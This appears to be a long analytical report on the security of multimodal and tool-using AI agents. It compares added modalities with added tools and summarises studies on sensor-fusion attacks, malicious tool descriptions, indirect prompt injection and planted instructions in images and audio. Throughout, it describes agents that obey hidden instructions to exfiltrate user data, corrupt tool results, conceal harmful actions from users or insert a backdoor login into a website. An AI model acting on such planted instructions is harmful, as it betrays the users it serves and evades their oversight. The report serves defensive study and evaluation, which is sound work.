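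The researchers had full knowledge of the fusion software they attacked, which came from two open-source driving systems. They tested three objects in 100 recorded driving scenes each, and the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. A 3D-printed object escaped detection by a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up it escaped both the camera and the lidar at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. In a simulator, a car running one of the systems hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Objects designed against one fusion method also worked against others about 75% of the time.

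That software is now several years old, but researchers have done little work on such attacks since. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, most of which attacked a single sensor. They also simulated an attack combining an infrared laser with false lidar signals, which made the fusion software report non-existent objects with high confidence. An attacker who controls both sensors can make a false object more convincing than an attacker who controls only one, because the sensors agree.

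### Fusion that learns from clean data

Many multimodal models have no explicit rule about whether their inputs must agree. They learn to combine inputs by training on clean examples, which does little to teach them to check one input against another.

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, trained small networks to recognise musical instruments in video clips. Without an attack, a network that used both sound and pictures was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for one that used only pictures. Tiny changes to the sound alone reduced the combined network's accuracy to between 6.7% and 50.0%, depending on the attack method, but couldn't affect the picture-only network. Adding sound therefore improved normal accuracy by about seven percentage points but gave an attacker who controlled only the sound a way to sharply reduce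 it. Changing both inputs lowered the combined network's accuracy further, to at most 15.4%, and to 0% under the two stronger methods.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, found the same weakness in models with three inputs, where two were always untouched. They then trained the fusion step to find the odd one out. An added network estimates the probability that each input is inconsistent with the others, as well as the probability that none is. The model also has four small fusion networks, one that uses all three inputs and three that each leave out a different one. It combines their outputs as

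$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the output of one fusion network and $o_i$ is the matching probability. If the model is 90% sure that the lidar data is the odd one out, the network that ignores lidar gets 90% of the weight.

The table shows accuracy, or average precision for the detection of cars. The ranges cover attacks on each of the three inputs in turn:

| Task | Ordinary fusion, no attack | Ordinary fusion, one input attacked | Trained to find the odd one out, one input attacked |
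|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cars | 93.5% | 1.6–14.3% | 85.1–89.8% |
| Recognising actions in a kitchen (verb only) | 59.0% | 0.1–0.2% | 46.5–48.5% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 79.8% | 39.5–56.9% | 66.1–73.2% |

When there was no attack, the defence lowered car detection accuracy only from 93.5% to 90.6% and slightly improved accuracy on the other two tasks. The attacks were also adaptive, meaning the researchers designed them with full knowledge of the defence, which makes the improvement more credible than a test against old attacks would.

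The added network worked better when the inputs overlapped more. In car detection, where all three inputs describe the same scene, it identified the tampered input at least 93.5% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where sound and movement can carry different information, it did so between 73.4% and 88.6% of the time. When the kitchen videos had not been tampered with, it correctly reported this only 66.8% of the time.

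Yang and colleagues also treated the three inputs as more independent than they were. In the car test, the inputs were a camera image, lidar data, and a depth map calculated from a pair of camera images. The researchers digitally altered one input at a time and left the other two clean. A person who changes the scene in front of the cameras could corrupt both the image and the depth map, leaving lidar in disagreement with the other two. The researchers left physical attacks, and attacks on several inputs at once, to future work.

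### A medical test that depends on the text

A newer study, *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues, 2025), reaches the more favourable conclusion that multimodal models resist attacks better than models with one modality. The researchers trained models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal from the images and an accompanying written report. Their results support the conclusion for attacks on the images, but not consistently for attacks on the text.

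They compared three kinds of fusion. Early fusion combines features of the image and text before classifying them, late fusion trains a final step to combine two separate predictions, and summed fusion simply adds the two predictions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms:

| Attack | Attacked modality alone | Early fusion | Late fusion | Summed fusion |
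|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Small optimised changes to the images | 0.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 37.3 | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Both of these attacks | – | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

The late-fusion model almost completely withstood an attack that reduced the image model's score to zero. But when the text was attacked, it did slightly worse than the text model alone. It had probably learned to rely on the text and largely ignore the images, which protects it from altered images without checking one input against the other. The text was unusually informative because it included the radiologist's written impression and often came close to stating the answer.

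When a system adds the scores from its text and image models, an attacker who can push one score far enough can override the other. For example, if the text model gives "abnormal" a score of +3 and the image model gives it −8 because the image was altered, the total is −5 and the system answers "normal", even though the text model was right.

The text attack was also crude. It produced phrases such as "The lungs are authorize", which a doctor reading the report would notice. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the models respond to garbled text than of what an attacker could get past a hospital.

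### Which rule does an assistant resemble?

Against a jailbreaker, a general assistant is more like a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle than one that brakes only when both do, because a jailbreak that works through one input doesn't need confirmation from another. Separate filters for text, images and sound don't require the inputs to agree, because a request has to pass only the filters for the modalities it uses.

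Planted instructions work in much the same way. The traveller's question about closing time gives the model no independent information about what the noticeboard ought to say, so there is nothing to compare it with. When two inputs do bear on the same fact, as with the contradictory closing times, the assistant resembles ordinary learned fusion more than a car that requires agreement. It has learned to combine inputs, and the conflict tests show that it doesn't choose between them consistently. (The accuracy figures for small classifiers don't carry over to large language models, which researchers would have to test separately.)

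A developer can still require two sources to agree before a particular decision. For example, a company might let an assistant approve a payment only if the amount on a scanned invoice matches the company's own purchase record. The earlier argument that an attacker is never worse off doesn't apply here, because an input that was once enough now needs confirmation. However, the assistant will also hold up legitimate payments when the scan is unclear or the record is out of date.

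Comparing the scanned invoice with the email it arrived in would offer much less protection. One is an image and the other is text, but the same sender wrote both and can make them agree.

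## How does adding a modality compare with adding a tool?

A new modality mainly lets hostile content reach the model in another form. A new tool can bring in content from another source, add a description that the model relies on, and let the model act outside the conversation. A tool that can send data, spend money or change files is usually more dangerous than a new modality. A calculator adds almost no risk, though, and in an agent that already has many tools, a new modality can open more routes for attack than one more tool would.

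### How an agent uses tools

A tool is an outside function that a model can call, such as a web search, an email account or a code interpreter. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. If the traveller asks for museum tickets on a free afternoon, the model might call a calendar tool to read her appointments, search for the opening hours and then call a booking tool. The model only writes the requests. Ordinary software runs each tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to choose its next step.

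A model chooses a tool by reading its description. Many applications get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic released in 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, defines a tool by its name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts, among other things.

Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, write each step of the loop as

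$$T_i = \text{select}(S_i, D), \qquad s_i = \text{exec}(T_i, S_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is the model's context at step $i$, $D$ is the set of descriptions of the available tools, $T_i$ is the set of tools the model selects, and $s_i$ is their output, which joins the context for the next step. A hostile web page or photograph affects only $S_i$. Someone who supplies a tool writes part of $D$ and, through the tool's output, part of every later context. A new modality changes the kinds of data that $S_i$ can contain, but it doesn't change the tool descriptions or the available functions.

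### What each addition brings

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The museum app with its photo button has a source, the noticeboard, but its only sink is its own answer. The sheet of paper can make the app give the traveller a wrong closing time. If the app can also pay for tickets, the same sheet might cost her money. Natanzi and Tang make the same point about text, which can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

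Tools differ in what they add to a model. A payment tool mainly adds an action, while an email tool adds both a source of input and an action. A web search adds a source, but it also sends the query to an outside server, so an attacker may be able to use it to get private data out. Every tool, even a calculator, adds a description.

| | Adding a modality | Adding a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Upload code, decoder and encoder; existing sources can deliver a new kind of data | The tool's results, name and descriptions |
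| Exit points | Usually none | The tool's actions, and any data the model sends to it |
| Damage potential | Mostly limited by what the system can already do | Depends on the tool's permissions, from almost none to very high |
| Attacker effort | Low for printed or spoken words, higher for optimised inputs | Low if the tool reads public content, higher if the attacker has to get his own tool installed |
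| Who decides to add it | Usually the model's developer, then the maker of the app | The maker of the app, an employer or the user |
| How often it changes | Usually with a new model or app release | Possibly between one use and the next |
| Can access be limited per task? | Yes, if the app withholds that kind of data from the model | Yes, if the app offers only the tools the task needs and the permissions are narrow enough |

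The entry for damage potential has an exception. A flaw in an image decoder, like the one in vLLM described earlier, can let an attacker run code on the server even if the model has no tools.

Tools can change quickly because the model's developer often doesn't control them. An MCP server can announce a new list of tools while an application is using it. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without asking the user again. A model probably wouldn't gain audio input without its developer or the app's maker doing something to add it.

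Developers can limit the tools available for each task, but they don't always do so. Under the MCP specification, a server can show different tools to callers with different permissions. But Li, Cui and colleagues note that the official documentation for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, recommends importing whole sets of tools so that the agent can choose among them. A tool's permissions may also be too broad. The NSA describes a GitHub tool that received access to all of a user's repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool with that access could read private code and publish it in a public repository.

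### Counting the paths

A rough way to compare the two kinds of growth is to count paths, where a path is one modality, one source of content and one action. Suppose the traveller's assistant accepts text, images, audio and video. It has five sources (uploads, web pages, emails, a calendar and a contact list) and six actions (answering, searching, sending email, editing the calendar, saving files and paying). With $M$ modalities, $S$ sources and $A$ actions, the number of paths is at most

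$$M \times S \times A = 4 \times 5 \times 6 = 120$$

The developer could now add either a fifth modality, such as depth maps from a phone, or a messaging tool, which adds one source (incoming messages) and one action (sending messages).

| Change | Calculation | Paths | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 5 × 6 | 120 | – |
| A fifth modality | 5 × 5 × 6 | 150 | 30 |
| A tool with one source | 4 × 6 × 6 | 144 | 24 |
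| A tool with one action | 4 × 5 × 7 | 140 | 20 |
| A tool with one source and one action | 4 × 6 × 7 | 168 | 48 |

The messaging tool adds more paths than the modality, but a tool that brings only a source or only an action adds fewer than the modality. The comparison also depends on how many modalities ($M$), sources ($S$) and actions ($A$) the assistant already has. A new modality adds $S \times A$ paths, and a tool with one source and one action adds $M(S + A + 1)$. If the assistant had started with only text and images, the messaging tool would have added 24 paths and a third modality 30. With four modalities, 12 sources and 12 actions, the tool would add 100 and the modality 144. So the count doesn't support a general rule that tools widen the attack surface more than modalities do.

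These totals are upper bounds because they assume that every source can deliver every modality and lead to every action. Suppose uploads can contain all four modalities, web pages and emails deliver only text and images, and the calendar and contact list deliver only text. There are then 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 combinations of source and modality, which with six actions gives 60 paths, half the maximum. If depth maps can arrive only as uploads, they add six paths instead of 30. A messaging tool that delivers only text adds one combination and one action, which raises the total to 11 × 7 = 77, an increase of 17 paths instead of 48.

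Some of the remaining paths may also be closed. An attacker may have no way to write to the contact list, or the app may not let the assistant send email after it has read a web page. However, the count covers only paths with one source and one action. It leaves out attacks through tool descriptions and attacks in which an agent reads a private file and then sends it to someone.

Some paths are also more dangerous than others. An invitation that gets the assistant to add a false appointment is a nuisance, while an email that gets it to transfer money may cause a serious loss. Suppose five of the six actions can each cost the traveller at most €10, and paying can cost her €1,000. Payments then account for 17% of the paths (20 of 120) but 95% of the possible damage (€1,000 of every €1,050). Requiring her to confirm each payment might therefore protect her more than removing two modalities.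 The attacker's effort matters too, so the ratio of damage potential to effort described earlier is a better measure than a plain count of paths, if someone can estimate it.

### Attacks through tool descriptions

The model needs a tool's description to decide when to call it. The MCP specification requires applications to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. The description is a separate field, and withholding it would make the tool harder to use.

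Li, Cui and colleagues studied how attackers can redirect an agent's work with a malicious tool described as a helper for a legitimate one. For instance, a financial news tool may need a company's stock-market symbol, and the malicious tool is described as a way to look it up. The researchers found that an agent tends to call the helper first even when the model could supply the symbol itself. The helper can then return false data, and in one test it replaced the symbol for Netflix with Nike's. It can also request information that seems relevant to the task, such as the user's address, and send it to the attacker.

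The researchers automated the attack and tested it on legitimate tools from two frameworks, LangChain and Llama-Index. They started with 281 tools and kept the 66 that didn't need paid accounts or a complicated set-up. For each tool, a language model wrote two malicious helpers, one to run before it and one to run after. An agent then carried out five tasks with each helper available. If a helper succeeded in fewer than three of the five, the program revised it and tried again. The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if the attack succeeded at least once in five rounds, and they checked the results by hand.

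| Result | Tools affected | Share of the 66 tools |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called the malicious helper before or after the tool | 50 | 76% |
| The helper collected data from the task | 48 | 73% |
| The helper corrupted the tool's input or results | 45 | 68% |

(The paper's introduction presents the last two percentages as shares of the hijacked tools, but the counts show that they are shares of all 66.)

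One success in five is a lenient criterion, but many attacks succeeded much more often. For at least half of the hijacked tools in each framework, a helper designed to run first succeeded in all five rounds. Helpers designed to run afterwards had median success rates of 60% for LangChain tools and 80% for Llama-Index tools.

The weakness is in how the agent chooses tools, so even a perfectly written tool can be attacked, and the 76% figure doesn't mean that 76% of the tools contain faulty code. The figures also don't measure how often agents have a malicious tool installed, because the researchers installed one in every test. They argue that an agent can easily end up with one, since developers import tools in bundles and some repositories accept tools without review.

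The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In a further test with LangChain tools, helpers designed to run first succeeded 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama-4-Scout. Li, Cui and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible because they are better at identifying how the helper relates to the legitimate tool. But Llama-4-Scout often called tools incorrectly, which probably explains part of its lower rate. Three models are too few to show a trend, and none of them is current.

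The application that connects a model to its tools also affects the risk. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested three applications by adding a malicious tool whose name closely resembled a legitimate one, and all three chose the malicious tool every time. The paper attributes this to the applications choosing tools by name without verifying where they came from. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven applications and found that the success rate of attacks through tool descriptions ranged from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in the code editor Cursor. The test used only four attacks, so 0% doesn't mean that Claude Desktop is immune.

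Attackers can use other parts of a tool too. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) covers 12 kinds of attack that together involve every component of a tool and every stage of a call. On Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, the success rates of five of these attacks ranged from 0% to 98.75%, so a developer who tested only one of them could greatly underestimate or overestimate how vulnerable the model is.

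### Attacks through text that tools return

An attacker who can write something that an existing tool will read doesn't need to supply a tool. OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like an ordinary message about a company restructuring, but contained instructions for the assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside website. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

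*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data, from a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models from 2025. Each scenario gave the agent a harmless task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the participant write part of the content the agent would read. In the email scenario, participants tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of this.

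Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate as people made more attempts, so even a low success rate may not protect an agent against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

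Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker usually has to guess. But the requirement to hide the attack lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of these also passed the concealment test. An attacker who wants money sent to his account may not care whether the user finds out soon afterwards. The rates also include failed drafts by inexperienced participants, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average.

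The rates are much lower than those from an earlier competition, but this doesn't show that agents became eight times safer, because the two competitions may have calculated their rates differently. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers the earlier competition, reports that planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks by the user 5.7%. Its table gives an overall rate of 12.7%, but the paper also reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4%, so the table must use a smaller denominator or a different kind of average. The newer competition's overall rate of 3.2% counts many attacks that people tried but never submitted for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submissions would raise it to 12.8%. Within the earlier competition, planted instructions worked nearly five times as often as direct attacks, though the two may have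 had different goals.

### Where the analogy holds

The argument about attack surface applies to tools as well as modalities. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, states that "every individual component in an agentic AI system widens the attack surface". All else being equal, this follows from the theorem by Manadhata and his co-authors, which has the same limits for tools as for modalities.

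Failures also overlap in both cases. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The scenarios involved different tools and tasks, but the attacks exploited the same weakness to some extent. Counting each attack as a separate vulnerability would exaggerate the problem, as would counting a plain-text weakness again for every combination of modalities that includes text.

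### Where it fails

Adding a modality or a tool can change how a system handles the inputs it already accepted. Adding a modality often involves retraining the model, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful text-only requests. Adding a tool doesn't change the model's weights, but it puts the tool's description in the model's context, which can change how the model uses its existing tools.

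The NSA describes a demonstration of this in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions got the assistant to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, which came from the trusted server. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to the hostile one only after its second use, so a review at installation would have missed the attack.

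A new modality has no obvious equivalent to this. An image encoder doesn't normally come with instructions about when to read the user's messages, and a stranger can't rewrite it between two conversations. Someone could tamper with an encoder before the developer installs it, but that would be a software supply chain attack, which tools are also exposed to.

But the distinction between forms and sources isn't always clear. The museum app's photo button added both a modality and a source of content that strangers could write. An always-on microphone also adds both, since anyone within earshot can supply content. By contrast, an agent that already reads web pages may gain little more than a new form of the same content when it can also see the pictures on them. A modality therefore tends to resemble a tool most when it is added to a simple app that had few outside sources.

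Jailbreakers supply the hostile content themselves, so extra sources of it matter less to them. A new modality gives them another way to express a forbidden request, while a new tool changes what they get if the request succeeds. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that produces only forbidden text in a chatbot can command a connected agent to read, write or send something.

### Why the two multiply

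If the developer of the traveller's assistant adds both the fifth modality and the messaging tool, the maximum number of paths rises to

$$5 \times 6 \times 7 = 210$$

Adding both the modality and the tool creates 90 more paths. Alone, the modality adds 30 and the tool adds 48, for a total of 78. The other 12 paths need both additions, because input in the new modality either arrives through the tool's new source or triggers its new action. The count for each addition therefore depends on the order of installation. The modality adds 30 paths if it comes first and 42 if the tool is already there.

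The combination can occur without anyone planning it. Under the MCP specification, a tool's result can contain text, images or audio. If a company has given a text-only agent 40 tools and then replaces the model with one that accepts images, any tool that returns images can now deliver malicious ones, provided the application passes them on. The company may not have reviewed any of the tools again, since none of them changed.

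Some tools also require a particular modality. Three models in the competition didn't accept images, so the organisers tested them in only 29 of the 37 scenarios, leaving out the eight in which an agent operates a computer from screenshots. These models avoided those attacks only because they couldn't do the work. A developer who wanted an agent to operate a computer this way would have to let it both receive images and take actions.

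Attacks in the competition succeeded on average 4.82% of the time against agents using ordinary tools, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding, but this doesn't show that image input is safer than text returned by a tool. The tasks differed, and the three models without image input counted only toward the averages for ordinary tools and coding. The paper reports that every model except Claude Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when using ordinary tools. By the paper's own figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an exception, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% with ordinary tools.

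A tester could measure the interaction by building four versions of one agent around the same model: a plain version, one with image input, one with an email tool and one with both. Suppose attackers achieve 4 of 100 goals against the plain version, 7 with images, 12 with email and 25 with both. Images alone add 3 and email alone adds 8, so if the effects were additive, attackers would achieve 15 goals against the version with both. The other 10 would come from the combination, and a developer who tested the two features separately would miss them.

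## What can a hostile image or recording make an agent do?

A hostile image can make an agent do almost anything its tools permit. In tests, agents have changed files, sent out private information and written a backdoor into a website after reading instructions in a picture. But the same instruction usually works less often in an image than in text, and the attacks that security companies have found in real use hid their instructions in text. Researchers have run far fewer tests with recordings.

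### From an image to a backdoor

In July, DeepKeep (2026), which sells AI security software, announced an attack it calls InkJect. In its example, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website and referred it to a public code repository. An image in the repository contained instructions that were hard for people to see. The model fetched the image as part of its work, then added a login system with an administrator account, which nobody had asked for. An attacker could have used that account to control the site.

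Several safeguards could have stopped this attack, each at a different step:

| Step | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Someone puts the image in a public repository | The developer uses only repositories she trusts |
| The agent fetches the image | The agent skips images that the task doesn't need |
| A filter checks the image | The filter inspects the picture itself, since DeepKeep says that skewed lettering defeated text recognition |
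| The model reads the instructions | The model's training has taught it to ignore instructions in fetched content |
| The model writes the login system | A separate program compares the changes with the request and blocks the extra ones |
| The developer publishes the code | A person reads the changes first |

The last two safeguards work even if nobody notices anything odd about the image. The request didn't include a login system, and a developer who read the changes would probably spot one.

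DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are susceptible. It says success rates varied between them, but its announcement doesn't include the rates, the number of attempts or any figures for the same instructions sent as text. The announcement also doesn't specify which model added the login system, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic changed anything after DeepKeep notified them. DeepKeep also claims that researchers had published little more than one paper on such attacks, but the studies below show that this is wrong. The announcement is evidence from a vendor that the attack can work, but it doesn't show how often.

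### Agents that work from screenshots

A coding agent may open an image only occasionally, but an agent that operates a computer from screenshots receives one at every step. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes such an agent as choosing each action based on its instructions, the current screenshot, and earlier screenshots and actions. If the traveller's agent books museum tickets on a page with an advertisement, the advertiser controls a small part of the current screenshot. The agent keeps that screenshot in its history, so the advertisement can also influence later steps.

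*Mind the Web* (2025) explains that hostile text on a web page can reach any web agent, whether the agent reads the page's code, a screenshot or both. Words inside an image reach only agents that process images.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents respond to instructions planted on a screen. Its 306 test cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest glasses or summarising the news. The agent then encounters a pop-up, chat message or email containing instructions to do something else, such as finding a file with bank details and copying the details into a form. More than half of the cases combine a leak of private data with another unauthorised action.

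An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. Three language models read each agent's log and decided this by majority vote, which matched human judgements 95% of the time. The table gives success rates for some of the agents:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
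| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The browser agents could also read the planted words as text in each page's code, so their rates don't show that images fooled them. The agents that controlled a whole computer relied on screenshots, so their rates, from 0% to 51%, are better evidence about images, though the models are now old.

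The paper credits Anthropic's defences for the lower rates in the first two rows. Those defences can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 3.7 did worse on Messenger with them than without them, and about equally badly on email. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases.

The user's task also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so a planted instruction to send something looks more like part of the user's request.

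More recent studies differ in how far they trace an attack's effects. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed small optimised patches in screenshots and traced their effects from the model's output to changes on the computer. Across 600 cases, the attack's success rate was 84.5% on the first measure, 47.0% on the second and 20.3% for the whole sequence from output to changes on the computer.

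Other studies stop measuring earlier in the attack. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that operate phones, using ten apps and eleven attack goals, and found all five vulnerable. It didn't measure whether later steps corrected the first wrong action or made it worse. Another 2026 paper called *MIRAGE*, about web agents, counts an attack as successful in its final stage only if the agent chooses the exact action and button the attacker intended. This is a strict test of the click, but it uses saved screenshots, so the click can't lead to a purchase.

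The phone study also found that realistic-looking attacks didn't succeed more often than crude ones. A filter that blocks badly made or out-of-place images could therefore stop many harmless pictures and still miss effective attacks.

### The same instruction as text and as an image

To isolate the effect of an image, a tester has to give the same agent the same words as text and as an image. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for ten models using AgentDojo, a collection of simulated jobs in banking, travel, office work and Slack, in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The agent received each tool result either as ordinary text or as a plain black-on-white image of that text.

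The researchers began with seven fixed attacks. Two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task, then searched for better ones. The results of that search cover only banking tasks, and they count a task as compromised if any of the attacks found by any of the attackers worked. The table gives attack success rates for the six models that took part in both tests:

| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Best attacks found, text | Best attacks found, image |
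|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Sending the attack as an image instead of text never raised the success rate, and for several models it lowered the rate a lot. But when attackers could search for better wording, the gap between text and images for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite shrank from about 41 percentage points to 2. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the gap was small with both fixed and searched wording, because they resisted most attacks in either form. A small part of the drop with images may come from agents doing less overall. Under the fixed attacks, for example, GPT-5.4 mini completed 64.9% of its legitimate tasks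 with images and 71.4% with text.

When a typed instruction contradicted one in a picture, six models followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often. Poor reading doesn't explain this gap, because the models followed a single harmless instruction almost every time, whether it was typed or in a picture. The researchers think the gap arises because developers mostly use typed examples to train models to follow instructions, and treat pictures as material to describe.

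They tested this explanation by training three open models on harmless instructions in images. Attacks in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. A developer who trains a model to operate computers or to take spoken and visual instructions could narrow the gap without meaning to.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues suggest that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviours, and that both are weaker for images. Their explanation would reconcile these results with the earlier evidence that some models refuse a typed request but answer it in a picture. Weaker refusal helps a jailbreaker, but weaker instruction-following makes it harder to control an agent with planted instructions.

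In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found exceptions. They planted instructions in documents and asked six models questions about the documents, so the attacks could change an answer but not trigger a tool. When told to add a marker to its answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite complied 94% of the time if the instruction was in text and 47% if it was in an image. But when told to replace its whole answer with a set phrase, Qwen3-VL-8B complied 78% of the time even if the instruction was in an image, compared with 99% in text. Larger lettering and higher resolution each raised this attack's success rate on Qwen by more than 25 percentage points.

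A single failed image can also make a model seem safer than it is. When an attacker had one attempt to make Qwen add a phrase to its answer, images succeeded 37 percentage points less often than text. When the attacker could try eight wordings, the gap shrank to about 3 points for Qwen but stayed large for GPT-5-nano.

Converting a page image back to text can make the attack stronger. On 89 documents, Qwen carried out the planted instructions 1.1% of the time when given page images, 41.8% when given imperfect transcripts made from those images by text recognition, and 71.0% when given the original text. A service that transcribes images so that a filter can inspect the words may therefore make its agent more likely to obey any instructions the filter misses.

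These comparisons replace text with an image, whereas a developer who adds a modality usually keeps the text. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) includes a test closer to this case. A web agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash received either a text description of each page or the same description with a screenshot. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with text alone and 11 of 105 with both. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the test is too small to rule out an increase in the success rate of about ten percentage points or a decrease of about six.

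DeepKeep says its images manipulated models that would flag and refuse the same attack as text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found the opposite on average for GPT-5.4 mini, which both teams tested. DeepKeep may have found particular cases where only the image worked, or the text may have triggered a filter that didn't inspect images. Its announcement doesn't include the figures needed to tell.

### Attacks that need pixels

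In the tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, the attacker controlled only the words, because the researchers' software chose the lettering and layout of the image. An attacker who makes the image can also choose the lettering and layout, or alter individual pixels. The researchers propose their method as a defence, but they say it offers no protection against content that is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned page.

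Some image attacks contain no words. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes altered images that change which item on a page a web agent picks. On a shopping site, the agent might still try to carry out the user's request but choose the attacker's product. A filter that looks for instructions would find none. Tests that send the same words in two forms also leave out this kind of attack, because it has no text equivalent.

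An image can also help a text attack. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that adding hostile images made some planted text succeed after it had failed alone. An attacker who can supply both may therefore gain from adding an image, even if images are weaker than text when each is used alone. The researchers also carried out their image attack from start to finish on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

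### Voice agents and robots

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues repeated their comparison with documents read aloud by a synthetic voice. An attack counted as successful if the model called the function the attacker wanted, whatever details it filled in. On GPT-Audio-Mini, the rate was 27.3% when the document was text and 1.3% when it was speech. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, it was 50.5% for text and 15.8% for speech. (The service rejected one of the text attacks before it reached the Qwen model, so the true gap there may be larger.)

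A voice assistant might not have this advantage, because it has to obey its owner's spoken commands and a planted voice arrives in the same form. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests hostile speech played at the same time as the user's on 11 agents, including ones built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o's audio model. It also includes physical tests and people's judgments of how noticeable the attacks were. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studies instructions hidden in recordings so that listeners don't hear them, including attempts to trigger tools. To find out what speech adds to the risk, researchers would need to compare a planted voice with planted text in an assistant that takes its user's commands by voice.

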